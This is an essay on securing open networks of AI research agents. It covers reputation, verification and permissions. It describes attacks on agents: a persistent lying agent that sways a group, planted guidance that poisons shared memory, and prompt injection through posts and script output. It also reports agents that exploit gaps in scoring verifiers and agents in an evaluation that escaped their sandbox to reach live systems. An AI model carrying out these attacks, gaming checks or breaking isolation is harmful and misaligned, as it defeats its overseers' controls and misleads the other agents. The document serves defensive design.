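Fresh identities are a problem for any system that gives newcomers a chance. EigenTrust, a reputation system for file-sharing networks, sends 10% of requests to members with a score of zero, since they could never earn a reputation otherwise. An attacker can fill that group with new accounts, using each to send one fake file before abandoning it. If there were 200 such accounts and 20 honest newcomers, the honest ones would get only about 9% of those requests.

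Kamvar and colleagues suggest making new accounts harder to create by requiring a task that computers can't do, such as reading distorted text. In a network for AI agents, that test would exclude the intended members.

The example network's limit on how much each account can submit has the same weakness. Even at five contributions each per week, 200 accounts could submit 1,000, as many as the whole network normally receives. A single limit shared by all new accounts would protect the reviewers, but honest newcomers would have to compete with the attacker's accounts for places.

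### Patient trust-building and xz Utils

Salehi-Abari and White's *DART* describes a "con-man attack", in which an agent behaves honestly several times, cheats when the stakes are high, and then rebuilds its victim's trust to cheat again. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't deal with a member who sends one infected file in every hundred.

The attack on xz Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include, is the model for this kind of patience. Lasse Collin maintained the tool largely alone and unpaid. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. During 2022, other little-known accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions.

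A version released in February 2024 contained a backdoor that, on some Linux systems, let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the software administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in late March after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. By then the code had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few of the systems that organisations relied on. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

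A reputation system would probably have favoured Jia Tan, who kept one name, did more than two years of useful work, and appeared to have support from other accounts. A registration puzzle or a signed card would have made no difference. Verifying the attacker's legal identity might have helped, although a well-funded organisation could have provided a real person with real papers. Freund caught the attack by investigating how the software behaved, with no reason to suspect the person who had published it.

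### What twenty good contributions prove

Suppose 2% of participants are deceptive. Honest participants are right 97% of the time and deceptive ones 95%, because they lie only occasionally. Each correct contribution then multiplies the odds that its sender is deceptive by 0.95/0.97. After 20 correct contributions in a row, the odds are:

(0.02/0.98) × (0.95/0.97)^20 ≈ 0.0204 × 0.659 ≈ 0.0135

Twenty correct contributions therefore reduce the original suspicion only from 2% to about 1.3%. Getting it down to 0.5% would take 68 correct contributions in a row, which only about one honest participant in eight would manage. A single mistake would cancel the effect of about 25 correct contributions.

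A track record is much more useful for detecting deceptive participants who fail often. If they were right only half the time, two failures in four contributions would raise the estimated probability of deception from 2% to 60%, and three in six would raise it to 93%. But a careless participant could produce the same record.

A malicious participant can also produce correct work as often as honest participants do until it attacks. In that case, the estimated probability that it is malicious stays at 2%, whether it has made 20 correct contributions or 2,000. In practice, its record may look even better than it should, because a backdoor counts as good work until somebody finds it.

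### How one persistent agent sways a group

Agents may also use reputation to decide which of their colleagues to believe. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, study this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people change their opinions in a group. In each round of discussion, an agent updates its belief as follows:

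new belief = γ × original belief + (1 − γ)α × current belief + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × neighbours' average belief

Each agent updates its belief using an average of its neighbours' beliefs, which gives more weight to neighbours it trusts more. The agent's attachment to its original belief is γ, and its resistance to changing its current one is α. If γ is zero for everyone else, one agent that never changes its mind eventually converts every agent connected to it, directly or through others, even if it is neither competent nor well regarded.

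When γ is above zero, the honest agents partly resist the attacker. Suppose γ is 0.2 and α is 0.5, five honest agents start out 90% confident in the right answer, and an attacker keeps insisting on a wrong one. If the honest agents can hear only the attacker, their confidence in the right answer falls to 54% after one round and 40% after two, and settles at 30%. It falls less if they can also hear one another.

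Abedini and colleagues tested the model's predictions by having groups of six agents, including one attacker, discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. They used six language models and counted how often honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. The table compares their averages with the equation's results for the invented group above, assuming each agent trusts its neighbours equally.

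| Attacker's position | Honest agents' final confidence in the right answer (invented group) | Honest agents who switched to a wrong answer (experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre, with the others hearing only the attacker | 30% | 65% |
| In a group where everyone hears everyone | 64% | 33% |
| At the edge, heard only by the agent at the centre | 71% at the centre, 78% elsewhere | 24% |

The equation also explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the agents' reported beliefs, depending on the language model and the set of questions. Larger groups and more stubborn agents generally resisted the attacker better, but stubborn agents are also slower to accept a good argument.

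Abedini and colleagues tried adjusting how much agents trusted each other. The system's owner gave the agents ten warm-up questions with known answers and scored the answer each agent gave before hearing from the others. The owner squared each agent's accuracy to get its trust weight, so an agent that was right 80% of the time received a weight of 0.64. The owner showed these weights beside the agents' messages and told the agents to follow the most trusted colleagues instead of the majority. The weights stayed fixed in one version, while in another the owner kept updating them on a random 20% of the later questions.

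The researchers also tested an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and then lied. The table gives the share of honest agents that switched to a wrong answer.

| Language model | No trust weights | Frozen weights | Frozen weights, attacker honest in warm-up | Updated weights, attacker honest in warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
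| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Frozen weights worked well against an attacker that lied from the start. They were far worse than no weights against an attacker that waited before lying, because the owner had told the other agents to believe that attacker. Updating the weights undid most of this harm, but with three of the five models the group still did worse than with no weights. The test was deliberately hard, since the attacker knew when the warm-up was taking place.

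The example network's summarising agent is in the most dangerous position in this experiment, because every agent that reads the morning digest hears from it. A "trusted" badge beside a participant's posts could keep other agents from adjusting how much they rely on that participant. The operator would do better to keep its records on participants private and use them to decide how closely to check each one, without telling other agents whom to believe.

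If it does publish scores, it should keep updating them with test questions that participants can't recognise. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might still lie only about decisions that the test questions don't cover. Those decisions matter most on a network devoted to unsolved problems.

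## Verification: checking the work instead of the worker

A verifier is a program or procedure that tests a contribution regardless of who sent it. If an agent claims to have packed some spheres without overlaps, for example, a verifier can measure the distances between them. For other work, an operator can only compare several participants' answers or rely on an informed opinion. Operators have to trust participants more as the test becomes less exact.

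### Exact verifiers

On EinsteinArena, every problem has a Python verifier that turns a submission into a single score. Bianchi and colleagues publish the code, and the server runs it on each submission in an isolated environment, so a submission that crashes or attacks the verifier should not affect the rest of the site. An agent takes first place only if it beats the best score by a minimum margin, which varies by problem. Without the margin, an agent could take the lead by improving a record's last digit, or because two computers round a number differently.

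Publishing an exact verifier is much safer than publishing a detector of suspicious posts. Attackers can study a published detector to evade it, but if a verifier has no gaps, an agent can pass it only by solving the problem. Publishing the verifier also lets outsiders reproduce a score or look for faults.

The sphere problem exposed one such fault. A submission lists the direction from the central sphere to each of the others. The verifier places a sphere of radius 1 in each direction, touching the central one, and measures how much each pair overlaps. With 594 spheres there are 176,121 pairs, and the arrangement is valid only if the overlaps add up to exactly zero.

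In April 2026, agents reduced the total overlap to about 10⁻⁵⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a program that subtracts such a small overlap from a distance of 2 gets 2 and detects no overlap. It could therefore have certified an invalid arrangement as a new record. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes how the site's staff improved the verifier overnight while agents were still overtaking each other for first place.

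The repaired verifier calculates with 80 digits, so it can detect far smaller overlaps than before, but it would still miss one of 10⁻⁹⁰. KawaiiCorgi's rounding solved this for the 594 spheres by making the relevant numbers whole, which let the verifier use exact arithmetic.

Bianchi and colleagues give formulas for all 604 positions in the final record, so anyone can check the 182,106 pairs without trusting the site or the agents.

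### Why agents find the gaps

An agent optimizing a score keeps any change that raises it. If a verifier has a gap, some invalid solutions will score better than every valid one, and the agent's search will tend towards them even if nobody intends to cheat. A flaw that affects one possible submission in a billion can therefore decide who tops the leaderboard. Testing the verifier on ordinary submissions would probably not reveal such a flaw.

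Bianchi and colleagues report that agents were "optimizing aggressively against the scoring function", and that they often had to strengthen verifiers against invalid solutions and numerical errors. Some of their verifiers still check only a sample of the places where a solution could fail. In one problem about prime numbers, a function must never exceed 1, and the verifier tests it at ten million random points. The verifier would miss a violation confined to one hundred-millionth of the range about 90% of the time.

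Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a verifier draws new random points on every run and catches a particular violation 99% of the time. An agent that submitted the same invalid solution 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting it accepted at least once.

Sampling can also be harmless if the error it introduces is much smaller than the claimed improvement. In another EinsteinArena problem, agents search for a polynomial whose largest value on a circle is as small as possible, and the verifier evaluates it at a million evenly spaced points. The true maximum may lie between two of them, but for a polynomial of this degree, the sampled maximum is too low by less than one part in ten million. The agents improved the record by more than 4%, so the error could not have produced their result. In a problem about packing 21 circles into a rectangle, they improved a record of about 2.37 by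 only about 0.0000001, so a much smaller error would matter.

The example network could run its fast scoring program on every submission and a slower, exact one on any result that would take first place. It should also keep the submissions it rejects. EinsteinArena doesn't store them, which saves space but discards evidence that an account has been looking for gaps in the checks.

### Formal proof

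A program that measures overlaps can confirm that 604 spheres fit, but showing that 605 don't fit would take a proof, because nobody can try every arrangement. Proofs are hard to check by hand, especially when they are long and come from strangers.

Lean is a language in which people and agents can write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and accepted axioms. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura compares a mathematician using Lean to a "program manager" who designs a project while people around the world fill in the missing pieces.

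Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 partly to test this way of working. Its aim was to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others. For example, if an operation gives the same result in either order, so that x ∗ y = y ∗ x, must it also satisfy (x ∗ y) ∗ z = x ∗ (y ∗ z)? The project had answered all 22,028,942 such questions by 14 April 2025.

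*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier online collaborations relied on moderators to review each contribution, which would have been impossible at the project's scale. It had more than fifty contributors, many of whom barely knew one another. A contributor claimed a task, wrote a proof in Lean and submitted it. Software compiled the proof and rechecked it with two further programs before a maintainer reviewed and accepted it. One of the hardest answers took several people several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

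Lean directly checked only some of the answers. Contributors proved 10,657 implications and refuted 586,925 others, and ordinary programs worked out the rest. For example, if law A implies law B and B implies law C, then A implies C. The complete table of answers therefore depends on those programs as well as on Lean.

### How a passing file can mislead

The kernel checks a proof against the statement in the file, but it can't check whether that statement is the one people care about. Bolan and colleagues note that only human review can catch a mismatch between the two.

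When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. Somebody who read only "checked in Lean" could easily assume that Lean had checked a proof of the whole conjecture.

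A Lean file can also add assumptions by declaring new axioms, and a theorem that relies on one is only as reliable as the axiom. Rute (2025) reckons that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also mentions the less visible trick of putting contradictory conditions before the theorem. Suppose a file introduces a number n that is both less than 3 and greater than 5. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of anything about it.

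The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks. It recommends the stricter ones for proofs that may be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. This is a sensible rule for an open network because it applies to the file and doesn't require accusing anyone.

| Check | What it catches | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Gaps and errors in the proof of this theorem | Honest authors of any imported files, and no false axioms |
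| List of axioms | Added axioms and unfinished proofs, including those in imported files | Nobody having bypassed the kernel |
| Rechecking with lean4checker | Simple ways of adding a theorem that the kernel never checked | Nobody having tampered with the stored files or the computer |
| Comparator | A changed statement, and more determined attacks on Lean or the computer | A correct original statement, a sound kernel and a secure isolated environment |

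The last of these tools, Comparator, is designed for hostile submissions. The operator states the theorem in a separate file, called the challenge, and the participant submits a file that should prove it. Comparator builds the submission in an isolated environment, exports the result, and confirms that the theorem statement and all the definitions behind it match those in the challenge. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs it through the kernel again. The tool's documentation, *Comparator*, warns operators not to compile the submission beforehand, because hostile code could alter the challenge file.

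Comparator is weaker when a challenge leaves a blank for the participant to fill in. The documentation gives the example of asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. A participant could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and then prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to the answer. The proof is valid but doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, so the documentation requires an additional check, perhaps by a person, of any submission that fills in a blank.

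### Bugs in the checker

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one that let a malicious program get any statement accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) says that comparator was unaffected. Six days later, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for a second bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that also affected comparator.

An independent checker called nanoda did not have the second bug, but Kumar showed that a single file could exploit that bug in Lean and a different one in nanoda. In his *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, de Moura reports that a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

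Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a third bug, outside the kernel, in the part of Lean that cuts up strings of text. The security company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Before the fix, Lean displayed its usual tick marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long.

In all three cases, a person or agent had to exploit a bug, which an honest author would be very unlikely to do by accident. A Lean proof remains much stronger evidence than a good track record. But agents that search hard for an accepted proof can find bugs in a checker just as they find gaps in a scoring program, so an operator should install fixes quickly and use more than one checker. Lean Kernel Arena runs more than a dozen checkers, written in languages from C++ to Haskell, on the same tests. The operator should also keep every accepted file so it can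 easily recheck them all after each fix.

Writing the statements is harder to automate. Left to Solve is an open network where anyone's agent can pick a mathematical problem and submit a proof, which a proof checker then accepts or rejects. The site lists 57,410 problems, but only 1,939 of them (3.4%) have a statement in Lean. An operator that let participants write the rest would have to review each statement carefully, since a participant could write one that is easy to prove.

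### Asking several participants

Many useful computations have no exact verifier and no practical formal proof. An operator may still be able to give the same job to several participants and compare their answers.

Volunteer computing projects, in which people lend their home computers to scientists, have checked work this way for decades. One use is searching radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. BOINC, the software behind many of these projects, can send copies of one job to different volunteers and accept an answer once enough of their results agree. The number that must agree is called the quorum. Projects have to decide how close two answers must be to count as matching, because different processors may round differently.

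Suppose three workers do a job independently and each is wrong 10% of the time. The chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

A majority vote therefore gives a wrong answer at most 2.8% of the time. The error rate would usually be lower, because two workers who make unrelated mistakes seldom give the same wrong answer.

Two colluding workers can agree on a wrong answer and outvote the third. If one attacker controls a tenth of all accounts and the operator picks three accounts at random, the attacker gets at least two of them 2.8% of the time. But accounts are easy to create, and an attacker with 200 accounts in a network with 300 honest ones would control the majority in about 35% of votes. The operator should choose the workers itself, because an attacker who could volunteer for particular jobs would control the majority more often.

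### Giving experienced workers fewer checks

Sending every job to three workers triples the amount of computation. In the early 2000s, Luis Sarmenta proposed a more efficient method, which estimates each worker's credibility and repeats a job only until the answer is credible enough. The operator starts by assuming that no more than a certain share of workers are saboteurs. It occasionally gives workers a job whose answer it already knows, and removes anyone who gets it wrong.

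A saboteur who cheats on a share c of jobs survives k of these tests with probability (1 − c)ᵏ. Cheating more often does more damage but makes discovery more likely. The chance that a saboteur passes k tests and then cheats on the next job is c(1 − c)ᵏ, which is never more than 1/(ek), where e is about 2.718. The chance that a surviving worker's next answer is bad is therefore at most

b / ((1 − b)ek)

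Suppose b is 10% and the operator will accept an error rate of 1%. An answer from a newcomer could be wrong 10% of the time. If two newcomers agree, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or 1.2%, which is still too high. If three agree, it is 0.14%. A worker who has passed five tests has an error rate of at most 0.8%, so the operator can accept that worker's answer without asking another worker.

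The formula assumes that saboteurs cheat at a steady rate and can't recognise the tests. A patient attacker, like the one behind the xz Utils backdoor, violates the first assumption by behaving perfectly until the attack. Sarmenta's method is therefore best for large numbers of similar jobs, none of which matters much alone. For a job that could do serious damage, an operator should still ask for a second answer, however many tests the worker has passed.

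### Copies of one model are not independent

Three agents built on the same language model have learned from the same data, so they will often fail on the same questions. Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time, all three give the same wrong answer to 8% of questions, and their remaining errors are independent. A majority vote is then wrong 8.1% of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring that below 8%.

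Using different models in a quorum helps less than one might expect, because when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Agents on different models may also use the same faulty software library or read the same poisoned post. On an open discussion board, agents can copy the first answer they see, which would make a quorum of three little better than a single answer.

The example network can reduce these problems by hiding answers until all the copies are in. It can also ask for different methods, such as an exact calculation from one agent and a simulation from another, which are less likely to produce the same error. The operator can see which method an agent used from its code, but can't easily tell which model wrote that code.

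### Agreement when nobody is in charge

On BOINC, the project compares the answers and records the result. Some networks have no such authority, so participants must agree among themselves, for instance on which of two results came first. A dishonest participant might then send different messages to different participants.

Computer scientists have known since the early 1980s that agreement can require at least 3f + 1 participants if up to f of them are Byzantine, meaning that they may do anything. Suppose there are n participants and messages can take any length of time to arrive. A participant can't wait for everybody, because f of them may never reply, so it has to decide after n − f replies. The missing participants may be honest but slow, so all f Byzantine ones could be among those that replied. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which must outnumber the f dishonest ones, so n must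 be greater than 3f.

Tolerating one Byzantine participant requires four participants in total, and tolerating ten requires 31. Lamport, Shostak and Pease found the same limit when messages arrive on time but are unsigned, which lets a traitor lie about what others said. If the messages also carry signatures that nobody can forge, a smaller group can reach agreement.

The bound assumes that participants know who is in the group and that no more than f are Byzantine. Both are hard to guarantee in an open network. An attacker with 200 accounts counts as 200 Byzantine participants, so the group would need at least 401 others.

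Agreement also doesn't make an answer true. If every honest agent runs the same model and makes the same mistake, the protocol will lead them to agree on the wrong answer. The example network doesn't need such a protocol for its leaderboard, because the operator keeps the database. It would need one only if participants were to run the leaderboard without trusting the operator.

### Checking a random sample

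If an operator can't afford to check or repeat everything, it can check some contributions at random. Suppose an account submits 100 items, ten of them false, and the operator checks 20. The chance of missing all ten is

(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095

Random checks are good at exposing an account that cheats repeatedly but poor at stopping a single attack. Suppose an account submits 100 items and the operator checks 20 of them at random. If ten items are false, the operator finds at least one of them about 90% of the time. It finds only two of the ten on average, but after finding one it can check the rest of the account's work. If only one item is false, the operator misses it 80% of the time.

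They can also deter cheating. Let s be the share of contributions checked, G what a participant gains from a false contribution that nobody catches, and F what it loses if caught. On average, a false contribution earns

(1 − s)G − sF

The expected payoff from cheating is negative when s > G/(G + F). The same condition applies to someone who keeps cheating until caught. At a checking rate of 20%, that person gets four false contributions accepted on average before being caught, so the penalty must exceed 4G.

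| Penalty for a caught cheat | Share the operator must check |
|---|---|
| Nine times the gain | More than 10% |
| Four times the gain | More than 20% |
| Equal to the gain | More than 50% |
| A tenth of the gain | More than 91% |
| Nothing | No rate below 100% is enough |

The condition assumes that participants know the checking rate, can't predict which items the operator will check, and care only about their average result. It also assumes that checks never miss a false contribution. If they detect only 90% of false contributions, the operator has to check proportionally more items, about 22% instead of 20%.

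The penalty for being caught cheating, F, cannot exceed the value of a participant's account, because the participant can abandon the account rather than accept a larger penalty. If a new account takes only a fraction of a second of computing to create, random checks deter almost nobody. The operator can increase F by delaying credit for completed work. Suppose a participant has 20 sound results awaiting confirmation, each worth a fifth of G, the gain from cheating once. If it would lose them all when caught, F is 4G, even if a new account takes no effort to create.

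Severe penalties also harm honest participants, because they make mistakes too. If an honest participant is wrong 3% of the time and the operator checks 20 of its contributions, there is a 46% chance that at least one is wrong. A rule that closed an account after one false result would therefore expel nearly half of such participants within 20 checks. The operator should reserve the full penalty for cases with evidence of deception, such as a log that contradicts the report, and require only a correction for other errors.

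Random checks also won't deter an attacker whose gain lies outside the network. A stolen password may be worth more to them than any account they could lose by being caught, so the operator should check everything that could expose a password.

### Work that has no cheap check

Some claims become easier to check if the participant has to provide more detail. For example, the operator could require the agent that said it had tried an optimisation method from 10,000 random starting points without beating the record to report the starting point and final score of every run. The operator could then repeat a few. If the agent had stopped after 40 runs and invented the rest, five runs chosen at random would almost certainly include an invented one, and its reported score would probably not match the repeated result.

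An agent that hid its successes would be harder to catch. If 100 of the 10,000 runs beat the record and the agent reported them as failures, each repeated run would have only a 1% chance of exposing it. The operator would need to repeat about 300 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. That is only 3% of the original work, so it may be worth doing before other agents abandon the method.

Research judgement is harder to divide up in this way. An agent may advise others to drop an idea, argue that an experiment measures the wrong thing, or conclude from 50 papers that a question is settled. The operator can check that the papers exist and contain the quoted passages, but it has no program that can decide whether the conclusion is right, and the evidence may not arrive for years. The operator could ask a language model to score such work, but the score would be another opinion rather than an exact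 test.

ClawdLab is a platform for AI research laboratories that tries to structure these judgements. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* describes its five roles. A scout reviews the literature, an analyst runs calculations, a critic challenges finished work and a synthesizer combines the results. The principal investigator plans the research and decides when to put finished work to a vote. Software enforces the roles, so a scout can't submit an analysis.

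Any member can file a critique of a finished task, and the laboratory must resolve it before voting. A strict majority decides the vote, but at least half the active members must take part and at least two must vote to approve or reject the work. Before calling the vote, the principal investigator is supposed to test the evidence with outside tools, such as a proof checker for mathematics or a program that predicts protein structures. The platform runs many of these tools through its own servers and records each request and result, which makes it harder for an agent to invent a calculation.

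The platform's designers argue that this also resists Sybil attacks. Extra accounts can do more research, but they can't call a vote or replace the evidence, so an attacker would need a dishonest principal investigator. This argument is reasonable when an attacker wants false results accepted, but weaker when the attacker wants to stop good ones. Somebody who controlled four of a laboratory's seven members could vote down every sound result, and even one hostile member could delay votes by filing repeated critiques. Any account can also claim a popular question from the public forum to start a new laboratory, which may give an attacker a way to become a principal investigator.

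The tool records are limited too, because they can show that a calculation took place and what it returned, but not that it was the right one. In a demonstration on errors in protein databases, a synthesizer agent joined a laboratory, combined two accepted pieces of work and posted its conclusions within five minutes, without human help. This is evidence that the process runs, but not that the conclusions were sound. When ClawdLab's designers described it in February 2026, only their own agents had used it, and they planned to add defences against prompt injection and coordinated voting before admitting outsiders.

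Their second platform, Beach.science, lets agents post ideas freely and would reward good ones with computing time. The planned scoring covers rigour, novelty and usefulness to other agents, and it measures usefulness partly by how often those agents cite or respond to a contribution. An attacker with many accounts could supply those citations itself, just as it could supply votes.

A more cautious design for the example network would store judgements separately from tested results. An agent reading the shared memory would see "this method failed in 10,000 runs, of which we repeated 300" in one place, and "this method is probably not worth pursuing" in another, with the author's name and reasons.

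## Permissions: limiting what a contribution can touch

Some harmful contributions will pass every check. The damage they do depends on what the agents that read them and the machines that run them are allowed to do. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction in a post can do little harm if it can only write a summary, but a great deal if it can also email participants and change the database. An operator therefore must decide whose words its agents should treat as instructions, and what those agents can do when they get this wrong.

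### Whose words count as instructions

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, should behave. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the business that built the application, and the person using it. Claude should treat instructions from anywhere else, including other people, other agents, web pages and shared documents, as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take account of them but decide what to do from its principals' guidance. It should be courteous to other agents that are courteous, but it doesn't have to obey them, and it may treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent.

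When one copy of Claude assigns work to others, it acts as their principal, so its instructions carry authority, while it treats whatever they send back only as information. This protects the assigning agent from the others but doesn't protect them from it. If a stranger's post fools the assigning agent, the others receive the stranger's wishes as legitimate orders. The assigning agent should therefore read as little outside text as possible.

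The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority, from the company's own fixed rules down through those of developers and users. Tool results, quoted text and attachments have no authority, and the model should ignore instructions in them unless someone with authority has delegated some. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". The new version lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. It also bars the model from getting round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

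The exception for delegated authority applies to the instructions that EinsteinArena publishes for agents. An owner who tells an agent to join the site and follow its registration file has delegated a little authority to that file, but none to the discussion board. The agent can still try a method recommended in a post if it expects the method to help its owner. Some cases are harder, such as a post that claims the registration file is out of date and gives new steps.

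### Why the model's own rule is not enough

Neither company promises that its models always follow these rules. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes a similar admission from OpenAI about the new Model Spec. Researchers have also seen live agents obey strangers. An open network will also include models whose developers publish no such rules, and models that their owners have altered.

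A small failure rate matters more when many agents read the same post. Suppose 500 agents read a malicious post, and each independently has a 99.5% chance of ignoring the instructions in it. The chance that at least one obeys is 92%. Agents built on the same model would tend to fail together, which makes it more likely that none obeys but also more likely that dozens do. Ordinary testing could easily miss a failure this rare. For example, OpenAI's test set for the Model Spec has 596 prompts covering 225 points, or fewer than three per point.

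Telling agents to be more suspicious also made some models refuse harmless requests. A limit enforced by ordinary software holds no matter how an injection is worded. For its own long-running agents, OpenAI relies on isolated environments, separate trusted services, automatic review, agent identities and monitoring as well as the model itself.

### Reading, proposing and writing

Under the general rule that security engineers call least privilege, each person or program gets only the rights its current task requires. On a collaboration network, it helps to separate three rights. Read rights let a participant see something, propose rights let it submit a change that waits for a check, and write rights let it make a change take effect. In the example network, a participant proposes a result, the scoring program tests it, and ordinary software updates the leaderboard.

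Read rights need limits because an agent can leak anything it can see. The summarising agent needs the previous day's posts but not participants' email addresses. Write rights to shared memory need the most care, since every agent that starts work later may read what was written there.

Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested what happens when a team reuses records of its successes. Three agents answered multiple-choice questions by discussing each one for two rounds and then voting. If the answer was correct, the system saved the whole discussion. Before each new question, it gave all three agents the three most similar records.

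One of the agents was malicious. It could not access the memory directly and had only the ordinary right to take part in the discussion. On up to three of the ten earlier questions, it helped the team get the current answer right but added misleading guidance about a later question to its reply. The experiment used 100 target questions from each of three test sets. The table shows how often the team switched to the attacker's chosen wrong answer on questions it otherwise answered correctly.

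| Condition | Reasoning questions | Common misconceptions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker makes the false claim in discussion, memory clean | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Memory poisoned, attacker absent from the target question | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Memory poisoned, attacker present | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| The same, with a more selective memory system | 22.2% | 34.2% | 39.5% |
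| Memory poisoned, attacker present, and an auditing agent finds nothing suspicious | 15.7% | 45.8% | 67.2% |

The same false claim was far more persuasive when it appeared in a record of the team's own success. On one medical question, an honest agent recognised which drug was dangerous for patients with heart disease, then chose a different answer because of a recommendation in the record. The team's overall accuracy on medical questions fell from 67% to 12%.

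Even with a perfect verifier, at least one poisoned record got into memory in more than 98% of cases. The system saved a discussion only if the team's answer matched the known correct one, but the verifier didn't check the surrounding text, which contained the harmful content.

The attacker knew the order of the questions and which one it wanted to spoil, advantages that a real attacker might lack. But an attacker on a network that publishes its list of open problems could often guess what others will work on next. The figures in the table come from a single run with one small model, GPT-5.4-nano, although a second model showed the same general pattern.

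The example network should therefore save only what the scoring program has tested, such as an arrangement of spheres and its score, and leave the discussion on the board. This loses some useful hints, which are much of the reason for saving discussions. The operator could keep selected comments with their authors' names and an "untested" label, though Ahn and Chang didn't test whether labels reduce the harm. The software should also record which agents read each entry, so staff can recheck later work if an entry turns out to be false.

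Under the new Model Spec, memories and earlier conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That is sensible for an assistant's memory of its own user, but a memory that strangers helped to write is much weaker evidence. An agent's software should therefore store the two kinds of memory separately.

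### Running other people's code

The example network has to run submitted code to test it. It can do so in a temporary environment that contains copies of the necessary files, has no passwords or network connection, and shuts down after a fixed time. A script that deletes its folder by mistake then deletes only a copy, and a malicious script that looks for passwords finds none and couldn't send them out anyway.

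A stranger's script can still do harm through its output, for example by printing a log that contains a prompt injection for an agent to read. Where possible, the software that receives the output should accept only the expected format, such as a list of coordinates, and discard everything else. If a script needs a dataset from the internet, the operator can download it beforehand so that the script doesn't need network access.

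Isolation can fail against a capable opponent. AGNTCY describes a 2026 OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents found an unknown flaw, escaped their isolated environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for anything that would help them finish the test. An ordinary faulty script is very unlikely to escape this way, but the engineer should still put the isolated environment on machines that hold nothing valuable.

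None of this protects participants who download the code and run it themselves. The code library could list the files and connections that each script used during its test, so that a participant's agent can allow only those.

### Credentials for one task

An operator can limit both how long a credential lasts and what it allows. Suppose the summarising agent works for ten minutes each morning. If its token expires after those ten minutes, a thief who finds it in a log at noon can't use it. Expiry doesn't protect against a prompt injection, which acts while the agent is working and the token is valid, but a narrow scope limits the damage. If the token only allows the agent to read the last day's posts, a hijacked agent can write a misleading digest but can't change anyone's results.

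The operator should issue an agent separate credentials for each task instead of one set for all its work. An agent that summarises posts in the morning and tests code in the afternoon would otherwise hold both sets of rights all day. In a 2025 guide to securing A2A, Red Hat warns of "authorization creep", the gradual build-up of rights beyond what the work requires.

A2A gives limited help with this. Its specification requires an agent to check a caller's rights on every operation, but each agent's developer decides what those rights are. The specification does not define a credential tied to a single task. A request also has no field that names the skill it calls on, so the receiving agent has to infer the skill from the message text. A company that wanted to let a partner's agent request reports but not restart servers would therefore have no fixed field to base the rule on. Red Hat adds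 that A2A has no specific control against injections that pass from agent to agent.

Task-based access control fills part of the gap. In AGNTCY's version, an administrator lists an agent's tools and marks each one as allowed, denied or needing approval. Software checks the list every time the agent calls a tool, so changes to the list take effect at the next call. This works because every tool call includes the tool's name, whereas a message to another agent may not specify the job.

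Despite the name, the current software does not limit permissions by task. An agent with permission to restart a server can do so during any task, including one unrelated to servers. AGNTCY acknowledges this and says a full version would need a credential that names the agent, the task, the permitted action and its target, and that expires when the task ends. AGNTCY's identity service does not issue such credentials yet.

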